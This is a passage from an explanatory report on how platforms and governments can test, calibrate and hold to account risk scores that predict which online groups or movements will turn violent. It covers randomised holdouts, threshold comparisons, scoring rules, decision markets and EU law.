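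A less intrusive trial randomises whether reviewers see the classifier's score and leaves every decision to them. D'Amour explains how a method from Ben-Michael and colleagues uses such a trial to compare errors even when many outcomes are missing. Suppose reviewers assess two large, randomly chosen sets of groups and see the scores for only one set. The reviewers limit 1,000 groups in each set. Among the groups they leave alone, 120 turn violent in the set without scores and 80 in the set with scores.

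Both sets began with about the same number of dangerous groups, so if reviewers missed 40 fewer dangerous groups with the scores, they must have limited about 40 more. Because they limited 1,000 groups either way, they also made about 40 fewer false alarms. The platform can learn this difference without finding out what any limited group would have done, but it can't learn how many of the 1,000 were false alarms.

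*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) randomises predictions to find out whether they change outcomes. A coin toss gives each case a prediction of yes or no, and a standard statistical test compares the two sets' outcomes. Randomising is necessary because a good model gives different predictions to cases that already differ, so comparing outcomes under ordinary predictions wouldn't show whether the predictions had any effect. On the platform, the full version would mean flagging thousands of harmless groups at random, so a responsible test would only withhold some genuine flags.

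Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on data from a Japanese fashion site that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section but not detectably in the women's. The effect was tiny and clicks were very rare, so even with random samples of 100,000 recommendations, the test detected the men's effect only 52% of the time. They call such cases "regions of indistinguishability", where an effect exists but the available sample is too small to reveal it. They suggest that if the necessary test would be too costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy the model.

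Their formula gives about 640 groups in each arm for the platform's case, half the figure above. It finds the sample size at which an average result would only just reach significance, so a platform that relied on it would miss a real halving of risk about half the time.

The method also assumes that a prediction affects every case in roughly the same way. If the platform's action provokes about as much violence as it prevents, harm will be almost equal in the two arms and the test will find no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result doesn't prove that predictions have no effect. The platform could compare the arms separately for high-scoring and low-scoring cases, but each comparison would need its own large sample.

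### Staged introduction

A platform can also switch the system on in different regions at different times, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. This is easier to defend than a holdout, because few companies can launch everywhere at once, so some regions would have to wait anyway. It also captures effects on neighbouring groups, since the whole region switches at once.

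Comparing regions with and without the system assumes that they would otherwise have followed similar paths and that events in one don't affect another. A wave of protest that reaches the southern regions first could ruin the comparison. Chance could ruin it too. Suppose the platform's 10,000 groups are spread evenly across ten regions, and five of the regions have the system. If acting on the groups the system flags halves their risk, the five regions without the system should have about ten serious harms that month and the five with it between five and six. But the regions with the system would still have at least as many harms about 15% of the time. The platform would need many months of data to distinguish the effect from chance, and by then every region may have the system.

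Chance delays allow a related comparison. If one group waits in a queue for an hour and a similar group waits for ten, the difference in outcomes may show the effect of the longer delay. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that earlier researchers relied on variation in how quickly human moderators acted, but that this method doesn't work when software acts immediately.

### Just above and just below the threshold

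Groups that score just above the threshold are almost the same as those just below it, but the platform limits only the ones above. Comparing the two sets comes close to a randomised experiment, and the platform still limits every group it normally would.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million public comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from the default view, and above a higher one, it deleted the comment and warned the user. The researchers compared comments on either side of each threshold, giving the most weight to those closest to it.

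Comments that scored below a threshold could still be deleted if users reported them, and other systems could prevent the deletion of comments that scored above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raises that chance by 50 percentage points and reduces later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion reduces them by 0.12.

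In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion prevented about 0.95 later interventions (comments that Facebook hid or deleted), compared with an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. The person who received the warning broke the rules less, and so did other participants. In longer threads, the researchers found no significant effect.

Users with no recent violations had about 0.12 fewer interventions in the week after a deletion, compared with an average of 0.23 just below the threshold. At first they also posted about 4.6 fewer comments a week, out of 13. After four weeks the difference in commenting was no longer significant, but they still had fewer violations. Deletion seems to have discouraged rule-breaking for longer than it discouraged speech. Hiding comments had no significant effect on violations or commenting.

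The study is unusually good evidence because it is large and used a real system, but it covers detection rather than forecasting. Its outcome also depends on the same enforcement system, so if users learned to phrase threats in ways that Facebook's systems missed, this would appear in the figures as better behaviour. And because Facebook would have hidden most of the comparison comments, the study compares deletion with hiding rather than with doing nothing.

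For the platform, the main limitation is that the comparison applies only at the threshold. Groups there have a risk of about 0.8%, and what works on them may not work on a group with a risk of 76%. Harm is also so rare there that detecting a fall from 0.8% to 0.4% takes about 5,900 groups on each side. That is more than 15 months of flags in the lowest band, many of which aren't close to the threshold. Still, the platform already leaves the groups just below the threshold alone, so their rate of harm shows roughly how dangerous the least certain flagged groups would have been without intervention.

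### Strict and lenient reviewers

If the platform assigns flagged groups to reviewers at random, it can also learn from the reviewers' disagreements. Judges, who do a similar job, can differ a great deal. The economist Emily Leslie recounts that criminologists in New Jersey reported in 1932 that the strictest judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to his court, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%.

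Suppose a strict reviewer limits 80% of flagged groups and a lenient one limits 40%. Harm follows 2.1% of all the strict reviewer's cases and 2.8% of all the lenient reviewer's. If the reviewers differ only in how often they act, limiting the additional 40% of groups reduced harm by 0.7 percentage points, so limiting a group reduces its risk by about 1.75 points. The calculation mixes two effects if the strict reviewer also removes groups that the lenient one would only slow down. It also requires about 7,700 cases for each reviewer, or two and a half years of flags.

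Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement to judge algorithms, in a method they call contraction. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The algorithm then hypothetically jails those it rates riskiest, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If the remaining defendants miss court less often than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm chose better. The analyst doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the algorithm only adds to the lenient judge's detentions. For the same reason, contraction can't show what would happen if a court released more people than its most lenient judge does.

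Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges raised the share of defendants jailed by 13 percentage points and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points, so roughly half of the extra detentions were unnecessary for that purpose. The study's better-known estimate, that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, is less secure because it depends on guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, although the results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges knew.

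The approach can also test whether human review helps. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Contraction suits bail better than it suits the platform, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, while a limited group can still riot. When contraction adds a limited group to the lenient reviewer's list, the analyst knows what the group did when left alone but not what it would have done under the limit, so the platform would need a separate estimate of how well limits work.

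### Blind expert review

If none of these comparisons is possible, the platform can ask experts what a group it limited would probably have done without the limits. Doctors face a similar question when a comatose patient dies after a hospital withdraws life support, because the death doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered with more treatment.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients who had died after such decisions or after further medical crises. Three or four specialists independently estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They all put the chance below 1% in 36% of cases and at 1% or more in 16%. In the remaining 48%, they disagreed about whether it was below 1%.

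Specialists from the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did. They may have known the patients' care better or been more inclined to accept their own hospital's decisions. Either way, a platform should be wary of letting its own staff judge whether its interventions were necessary.

The reviewers also knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely. To check the reviewers' judgment, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered and hid that outcome. A platform could make the whole review blind by showing reviewers each group as it was when flagged, without its score or any later events, and mixing in groups whose outcomes the platform knows. But 30 randomly chosen flagged groups would include only about one dangerous group, so the platform would have to add dangerous groups from its past. The work is also slow.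 The medical review took 1,032 expert-hours, and at that rate the platform's 517 monthly flags would take about 370 expert-hours.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these medical reviews to test prediction models in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Two models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's probabilities differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the second's by 5. The second model had learned from the experts' estimates, but its probabilities for the patients with known outcomes were much less accurate. So two models can rank the patients with known outcomes equally well and still give very different probabilities for the others.

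Agreement with experts doesn't show which model is right, and experts on unrest probably deserve less trust than these doctors. A specialist in cardiac arrest sees many patients recover or die, but few people have watched hundreds of small online groups from the beginning, and many of those people work for the organisations whose decisions are under review.

### Why movements are harder to test than posts

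A holdout works only if limiting one group doesn't affect the others. D'Amour lists this "no interference" condition among the assumptions behind Ben-Michael and colleagues' method. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of navigation apps, where a driver's travel time depends on the routes recommended to other drivers. Movements are similar, since a group's members have friends in other groups and can join those instead.

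Interference between groups can make a useless action look effective. Each arm of the platform's five-month test has about 45 dangerous groups. Suppose that limiting a group only sends its angriest members to a held-out group, so that 22 attacks move from one arm to the other. The platform would record 23 harms among limited groups and 67 in the holdout, and conclude that its action prevents two-thirds of the harm, even though the total would still be 90. Interference can also make an action look weaker than it is. If limiting one group calms its neighbours, as deletions on Facebook calmed other people in the thread, the holdout becomes safer too.

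The usual remedy is to assign whole networks of groups to one arm or the other, so that members who move between connected groups stay in the same arm. But groups in a network tend to turn violent or stay peaceful together, so each adds less information. With 20 flagged groups in each network and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the platform would need about 3,800 groups in each arm instead of 1,300, and the test would take 15 months instead of five.

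Large movements may provide almost no separate outcomes to compare. The 66 Stop the Steal groups still active after the Capitol riot share that riot as a single outcome. If most of the platform's 18 dangerous groups in a month are planning for the same Saturday, they amount to little more than one outcome. Facebook's belief that it stopped the Patriot Party also rests on a single movement, with no comparison. Randomising by country would avoid some of these problems, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and the largest movements cross borders.

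Organisers can also adapt while the test is running, so a platform may find an effect in the first month and none in the fifth. An average over all five months would hide that change. Some organisers may behave better because they know the platform limits groups. If organisers in the holdout don't know they are exempt, they will be just as careful, and the test will miss this benefit.

Single posts allow much better tests, because there are millions of them and most have little effect on one another. A platform could measure how much a circuit breaker slows individual posts without holding out a group. The results would help it choose between tools, but they wouldn't show how much violence each one prevents.

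## Can the risk scores be calibrated?

Checking whether a risk score of 10% is well calibrated requires first deciding which risk it estimates. It can be the risk under present policy, which includes the effect of whatever the platform or police would normally do. It can also be the risk if nobody acts, or the risk if a particular action is taken, with a separate score for each possible action.

On the imaginary platform, 18 of the 517 groups flagged in a month would cause serious harm if left alone, a risk of 3.5%. If limiting a group prevents 80% of the harm and the platform limits all 517, only about four cause serious harm, or 0.7%. A score of 3.5% is then correct as an estimate of the risk without limits, but five times too high as an estimate of the risk with them. To decide whether the limits are worthwhile, the platform needs the difference between the two risks, 2.8 percentage points,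 which is how much the limits reduce the risk.

### Retraining after a successful intervention

Confusing these meanings is most dangerous when the platform retrains its classifier. Suppose the platform limits any group with a score of at least 1% and retrains every month on the previous month's outcomes. For simplicity, suppose also that all 517 groups have the same 3.5% risk.

In March the platform limits these groups, and 0.7% of them cause harm. The retrained classifier therefore gives similar groups a score of 0.7% in April. The platform doesn't limit them, and about 18 cause harm instead of four. In May the classifier, retrained on April's outcomes, flags such groups again. Each new version fits the latest data better than the one before, so the engineers might see steady improvement while the platform stops limiting these groups every second month.

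One partial fix is to give less weight to outcomes that an earlier decision may have influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for systems that predict whether treatment is pointless, but notes that it leaves less data to learn from. That loss would be severe on the platform, because 18 of the 20 dangerous groups are flagged, and a classifier trained without them would have only two examples of danger a month.

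Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that withholds a machine for oxygenating the blood from patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants in that group, more of them may die because they don't get the machine. The machine might later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital's records would not show it.

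### Accurate models that do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can stay accurate after a hospital starts using it even though the resulting decisions hurt patients. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner. This widens the survival gap between them and other patients, and the model separates the two groups better than before.

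The same can happen when an organisation acts on high-risk cases. The next table shows how the platform's apparent recall would change under three assumptions about the effect of its limits.

| Effect of limiting flagged groups | Flagged groups that cause harm | All groups that cause harm | Share of harmful groups that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| Prevents 80% of the harm | about 4 | about 6 | 64% |
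| Provokes violence and doubles the harm | 36 | 38 | 95% |

By this figure, the classifier looks worst when the limits prevent attacks and best when they cause them. A manager who watched only this figure might switch off a system that was preventing 14 attacks a month and keep one that was causing 18.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it is put to use, then its use either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. On the platform, a risk of 3.5% both before and after launch would suggest that the limits do nothing. But the proof assumes that there are only two types of patient and that the previous policy was to treat everyone or no one. The platform's groups are more varied, so the risk could also stay the same because the limits prevent some attacks and provoke as many others.

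Risk models should be judged by outcomes rather than accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors get access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. They also recommend building models that predict the outcome under each treatment.

### A forecast for each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when forecasts of this kind can be correct. In its epidemic example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is certain without it. No single probability is then a correct forecast, for the same reason that none was correct for the city that banned marches at 20%.

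The forecaster can avoid the problem by making two forecasts, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials choose distancing, no outbreak follows, and both forecasts are correct. The platform could similarly give each flagged group two scores, such as 3.5% if the platform leaves it alone and 0.7% if the platform limits it.

This works because of a condition called forecast-invariance, which requires that once the action is fixed, the probability of the outcome does not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows which things influence which, but not how strongly, this condition is exactly what guarantees that a correct forecast exists.

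Forecast-invariance is plausible for a score that nobody outside the platform sees and that triggers one standard response, but much less plausible for a public warning about a march. Officers who have read that violence is likely may behave more aggressively, even if the number of officers is the same. Peaceful marchers may stay at home, leaving a rougher crowd. The forecaster could define the actions more narrowly, for instance by separating a calm deployment from an aggressive one, but each forecast would then be based on fewer past cases. Boeken and colleagues say that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

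### Checking only half of the forecast

Forecasters are usually judged with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where harm counts as 1, no harm counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the risk is 10% has an expected score of 0.09 if they report 10%, but 0.10 if they report 0% or 20%.

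That guarantee can fail when the forecast affects the decision. If the platform limits a group, it learns whether the 0.7% forecast was reasonable but nothing about the 3.5% one. A supplier that is paid for accuracy can exploit this. The expected Brier penalty for an honest forecast is about 0.034 for a group left alone and about 0.007 for a limited one, because rarer events are easier to predict. The supplier therefore gains by claiming that a group has a 20% risk if left alone, since the platform then limits the group and nobody checks the 20% forecast.

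Boeken and colleagues give a similar example about traffic, in which a forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam on an unpredictable road so that everyone takes a road whose traffic is easier to forecast. They prove that when forecasts influence decisions, ordinary scoring rules cannot in general guarantee correct forecasts, even if forecast-invariance holds.

The first of two proposed repairs is to pay forecasters according to how well things turn out for whoever makes the decision, perhaps with a small bonus for accuracy. Forecasters then want the best action to be taken. But the platform would have to put a value on each attack and each false alarm, and people disagree deeply about those values.

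The second repair estimates how much of the penalty was unavoidable and subtracts it. In the example, an honest supplier's expected penalty is entirely due to chance, so its corrected penalty would average zero whether or not the platform limited the group. This removes the reward for exaggerating but doesn't punish exaggeration, because the platform still never sees what happens to such groups when it doesn't limit them.

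### Why decision markets need some randomness

Economists found the same problem in decision markets. In a prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as a probability. A decision market consists of one such market for each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A at 60% and developer B at 80%. An expert agrees with the market about B but thinks A's true chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, since the bets on A are void. But the expert is paid for accuracy, so they have a reason to push B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, the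 worse developer, and the expert profits from having improved the forecast about A.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. The market must then give more weight to forecasts about unlikely actions. If an action with a 1% chance is taken, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100, which exactly offsets how rarely that forecast can be checked.

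The platform could meet this condition by leaving a small random share of flagged groups alone, for example 1%. That is about five groups a month, and at a 3.5% risk one of them would turn violent roughly every six months. That single outcome would count a hundredfold, so the supplier's pay would depend mostly on luck. Chen and colleagues show that making an action less likely also increases the market organiser's maximum possible loss. The condition is even harder to meet for a city deciding whether to ban marches, because it would have to ban a few peaceful marches by lottery and allow a few that looked dangerous.

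*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid the randomness. Experts are paid based on their forecasts of a proxy, which is related to the consequences but can be observed whichever action is taken. For an online group, the proxy might be the number of weapons its members already own. But most of what a platform can easily observe, such as threats in posts, may change when it limits the group, and a proxy that doesn't change may be only weakly related to violence.

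### Telling a 2% risk from a 4% risk

Calibration is slow to check when harm is rare, even with honest forecasts and a random holdout. Suppose the platform considers failing to limit a dangerous group 30 times as bad as limiting a harmless one. Its break-even risk is then about 3.2%, so it should limit a group with a 4% risk but not one with a 2% risk.

When the platform leaves alone 100 groups that each have a score of 2%, it should expect two to cause harm if the score is correct and four if the real risk is 4%. But even at 4%, two or fewer groups would cause harm about 23% of the time, so 100 groups are too few to tell reliably whether the score is correct. The next table shows how many groups the platform needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real risk twice the score, with a 5% chance of rejecting a correct score.

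| Score | Real risk | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 36 |
| 2% | 4% | about 480 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 4,900 |

Each tenfold drop in risk means the check needs more than ten times as many groups. If risk scores follow the bell curves used earlier, only about 60 of the platform's groups each month have a risk between 2% and 4%. Collecting 480 of them would take eight months, and the platform could not act on any of them. Comparing groups at 2% risk with groups at 4% risk takes about 1,140 of each.

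The platform can get an answer sooner by checking the average risk of all flagged groups. But an average of 3.5% could be correct even if the scores were too high for tenants' groups and too low for armed ones. At the extreme, a classifier that gave all 10,000 groups the base rate of 0.2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

### When reviewers disagree about the outcome

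So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on which groups caused harm. Suppose 100 movements each have a score of 10%, and two panels review the outcomes. The first panel counts a blocked motorway as harm and finds ten harmful movements, while the second counts only injuries and finds three. The same scores are well calibrated by the first panel's definition and more than three times too high by the second's. More data would not settle which panel is right, because they agree about what happened and disagree about what counts as harm.

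If a company trains its classifier on the first panel's labels, a score of 10% means a 10% chance that this panel would object. Someone with the second panel's views should read it as a much smaller risk. A majority vote produces a single label but hides the disagreement, because a movement that 51% of reviewers consider harmful gets the same label as one they all consider harmful.

The best remedy is to forecast events that people with opposing views would record in the same way, such as at least one person needing hospital treatment or a road staying closed for more than six hours. A platform could publish a separate score for each kind of event. The two panels would still disagree about whether a closed road justifies limiting a group, but they could agree on whether the forecasts were calibrated.

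### Rewarding agreement

Sometimes there is no event to check a risk score against. Whether a viral story is misleading, for instance, may remain a matter of judgment. Researchers have designed many ways to reward honest judgments that nobody can check, and all of them compare people's answers with one another.

The simplest scheme is to pay people when their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates its weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species will still write "lynx", because that is what others are likely to write. On the platform, a reviewer may know that a group's planned "attack" is a water fight. If other reviewers are likely to call the group dangerous, this reviewer would earn more by doing the same, and the platform would lose the private knowledge it needs.

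Peer prediction is meant to fix this by paying reviewers for the information in their answers rather than for matching each other. It uses each reviewer's answer to forecast what another reviewer will say, and pays the first reviewer according to the forecast's accuracy. Suppose 5% of reviewers would normally call a group dangerous, but 30% would if a colleague had honestly done so. If the first reviewer calls the group dangerous, the forecast is a 30% chance that the second will too. Under the right assumptions, honesty is each reviewer's best choice as long as the others are honest.

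The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of reviewers call a group dangerous but the average prediction was 15%, "dangerous" earns a bonus. The idea is that people tend to overestimate how many others share their view, so an honest answer is more likely to be surprisingly common. A reviewer with an unpopular opinion can therefore earn the bonus by giving it.

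Both methods can encourage people to report their beliefs honestly, but they cannot show that those beliefs are true. If a hoax has fooled every reviewer, their honest answers will all be wrong. The methods also assume that people care only about the payment, but a reviewer who supports or fears a movement may care far more about what the platform does to it.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and found the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, partly because most are too complicated for participants to understand. He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Simpler versions have done better. In one experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten questions. Those told they would earn the most by predicting superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. This is encouraging, but the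 superforecasters had already proved themselves on questions with known answers, and nobody has a comparable record of judging which small movements would have turned violent.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, and mentions judging misinformation and estimating the effects of policies as possible uses. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then pays most forecasters according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee. The final forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the others.

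Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that all participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs and have separate pieces of evidence with unrelated errors. Dishonest equilibria also exist, such as one in which everyone repeats the same number and earns no reward.

Forecasts about movements violate several of these assumptions. Most forecasters would read the same public posts, so the combined forecast could repeat a mistake they all share. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) lists two further assumptions that its author finds worrying: the forecasts must not affect the outcome, and the participants must not care what the outcome is. A market that helps a platform decide whether to limit a political group would violate both.

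Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, studies the related risk that paid advisers influence the answer used to judge them. He proposes letting their advice inform the decision but scoring each adviser against a label produced without that adviser's report. He also shows that if advisers are all scored against a shared record that includes their own advice, their incentive to be honest can shrink rapidly as more advisers with overlapping information join. For the platform, this means reviewers who have seen the classifier's score shouldn't provide the labels used to test the classifier. Della Penna acknowledges that keeping an adviser's report out of the label doesn't prevent collusion or improve a poor judge.

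### Checking whether forecasts are coherent

Forecasts can also be checked against one another before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 50% chance that a march will turn violent and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of these forecasts is wrong, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models with ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. More than half the time, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave an event and its opposite probabilities at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. Across the models, consistency on some checks was closely related to accuracy. The check that tracked accuracy best was on conditional probabilities, where the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second if the first happens, should equal the chance of both. Inconsistency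 on this check correlated at about 0.9 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites, and at about 0.7 on questions made from news articles. The check on opposites was far less reliable, with a positive correlation on the first set of questions and a slightly negative one on the second.

Consistency and accuracy are related partly because better models tend to have more of both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten consistency checks, though not the one on conditional probabilities.

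A consistency check can catch confusion between the three meanings of a risk score. Suppose the platform tosses a coin to decide whether to limit each flagged group. If the risk is 3.5% without limits and 0.7% with them, the risk under this policy must be 2.1%, halfway between the two. If a classifier reports 3.5%, 0.7% and 3%, at least one of those figures is wrong. The check would miss an error that doubled all three correct figures, to 7%, 1.4% and 4.2%, because the third would still be halfway between the first two.

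### Which scores can be calibrated?

Risk scores are easiest to calibrate for frequent events that people can observe quickly and record consistently. A platform could calibrate forecasts of how many people will see a post, with and without a circuit breaker, by slowing some posts at random. Forecasts of whether a protest will take place are also good candidates if the forecaster doesn't intervene and newspapers record the result, as with EMBERS.

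Ordinary records can be enough to calibrate a score for the risk under present policy. The score is useful for planning, such as deciding how many ambulances a city needs on a Saturday with its usual policing. It becomes unreliable as soon as the policy changes, and it should never be used to estimate what would happen if the city did not respond at all.

Calibrating scores for serious violence by small groups, with and without intervention, is barely possible. A large platform that randomly left some flagged groups alone could check the average risk within a few months, and could discover fairly soon that a score of 40% should have been 20%. But organisers would have moved to new apps and vocabulary before it could tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk. Since most flagged groups have low scores, the platform should give them a broad range, such as 1–5%, and choose actions that would be reasonable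 anywhere in that range.

A risk score for a single national movement cannot be usefully calibrated. If an adviser tells a minister that a movement has a 10% chance of turning violent unless the government bans it, there is no set of a hundred similar movements to check that figure against. If the government then bans the movement, nobody will learn whether it would have turned violent without the ban. The adviser's record on other questions may be a reason to take the figure seriously, but it is still a judgment, and the minister should present it to the public as one.

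## Who can be held to account for a mistaken intervention?

If a minister bans a march because of an estimated 10% risk of violence, nobody can prove the decision wrong. But marchers, courts and members of parliament can still ask what evidence the minister had, who approved the ban, and how it affected the people who wanted to march. Accountability means somebody has to answer these questions and may face a penalty if the answers are bad.

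Accountability requires notice to the people affected, a record of the forecast and the reason for acting on it, a way to contest the decision, independent measurement of errors, and consequences for whoever is at fault. These requirements work reasonably well when a platform removes a post that broke a rule, but early intervention makes all of them harder to meet.

### Where early intervention breaks accountability

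The organisers of a tenants' group find out within minutes if a platform removes it, but they and the neighbours who would have joined may never find out if the platform only shows the group's posts to fewer people. Platforms sometimes have a good reason to keep quiet, because a warning would help a real arsonist move to another app. Telling the group a month later would avoid most of that danger, but the council vote it hoped to influence would already have taken place.

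The record has to exist before anyone knows the outcome, or staff can change their account of what they expected. It should state the predicted harm, the place and period, the score, the threshold, the posts that raised the score, and why the reviewer chose that action. EMBERS's audit trail shows that software can store most of this automatically. The Philadelphia police bulletin about data centres did not include even a date or a probability.

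On appeal, a second reviewer can check whether a post broke a rule by reading it, but can't check a forecast in the same way. Suppose a platform limits a group because it forecasts a 4% risk that the group will cause serious harm. The organiser can correct facts, for instance by explaining that the planned "attack" is a water fight, and she can argue that the response was too harsh. But she can't refute the 4% by pointing out that her group stayed peaceful, since at that risk 96% of such groups would do so anyway. The platform could also say that the group stayed peaceful because of the limits.

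If an intervention stops a movement from forming, its would-be members never meet, so no one can complain on its behalf or show a court what it would have achieved. Even an existing campaign that lost its vote would struggle to prove that it would have won with more visibility, so compensation for individual losses will rarely work. Regulators have a better chance of punishing failures they can establish, such as missing records or a refusal to measure errors. Measuring errors requires one of the comparisons described earlier, such as a holdout, because only people who noticed something will complain.

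### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, addresses all five requirements to some extent. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or demotes a user's content to send that user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule the platform relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to appeal. According to the act's preamble, this covers shadow banning, in which a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them.

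The duty to give reasons applies only if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal or contrary to its terms. A platform that slows every fast-growing post for an hour, whatever its content, could argue that it has only made a ranking choice. It would still have to describe the main features of its ranking system in its terms, but it might not owe any particular author an explanation. If the platform instead wrote a rule against groups that are "likely to lead to violence", each restricted group would get a statement, though the reason given might be little more than a reference to that rule.

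Users have at least six months from the day the platform informs them of a decision to complain to it. The platform can't rely on automated tools alone to answer the complaint. Users may then go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. An organisation can complain on a user's behalf, which helps people who lack time or legal knowledge but not those who never learned of the decision.

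Article 15 also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. These figures usually come from successful appeals or from staff rechecking a sample of decisions, and neither method measures whether a forecast was right. Suppose the imaginary platform limits its 517 flagged groups, 50 of the 499 harmless ones complain, and the platform restores 30. It could report an error rate of about 6%, although 96.5% of its flags were false. If staff instead check the decisions against a rule that allows limits on any group above the threshold, all 517 comply and the reported error rate is zero.

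Other duties could produce better evidence. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the risks they create to both public security and freedom of expression, so they have to consider misses as well as false alarms. They must also pay for an independent audit every year of whether they meet their obligations under the act. An auditor might ask how a platform knows that its early interventions work, but the act doesn't require the platform to run a holdout.

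The third duty is to give researchers access to data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study risks in the EU and the measures platforms take against them. They could use scores and enforcement logs to compare groups just above and just below a threshold. But if the platform limited every flagged group, researchers cannot learn what those groups would have done otherwise, even with full access to the data.

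Under the DSA's separate crisis procedure, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to assess how their services contribute to a serious threat to public security or public health, and to take measures against it. A board of national regulators must first recommend this. The platform chooses the measures. The Commission must publish its decision, which can apply for up to three months and be extended for up to three more. Voluntary crisis protocols must include a way of reporting publicly on the measures, how long they lasted and what they achieved. These are useful safeguards for a forecast-driven response, although a report on what a measure achieved is reliable only if it rests on a sound comparison.

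Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But the act does not penalise a platform merely because its forecasts are often wrong.

### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

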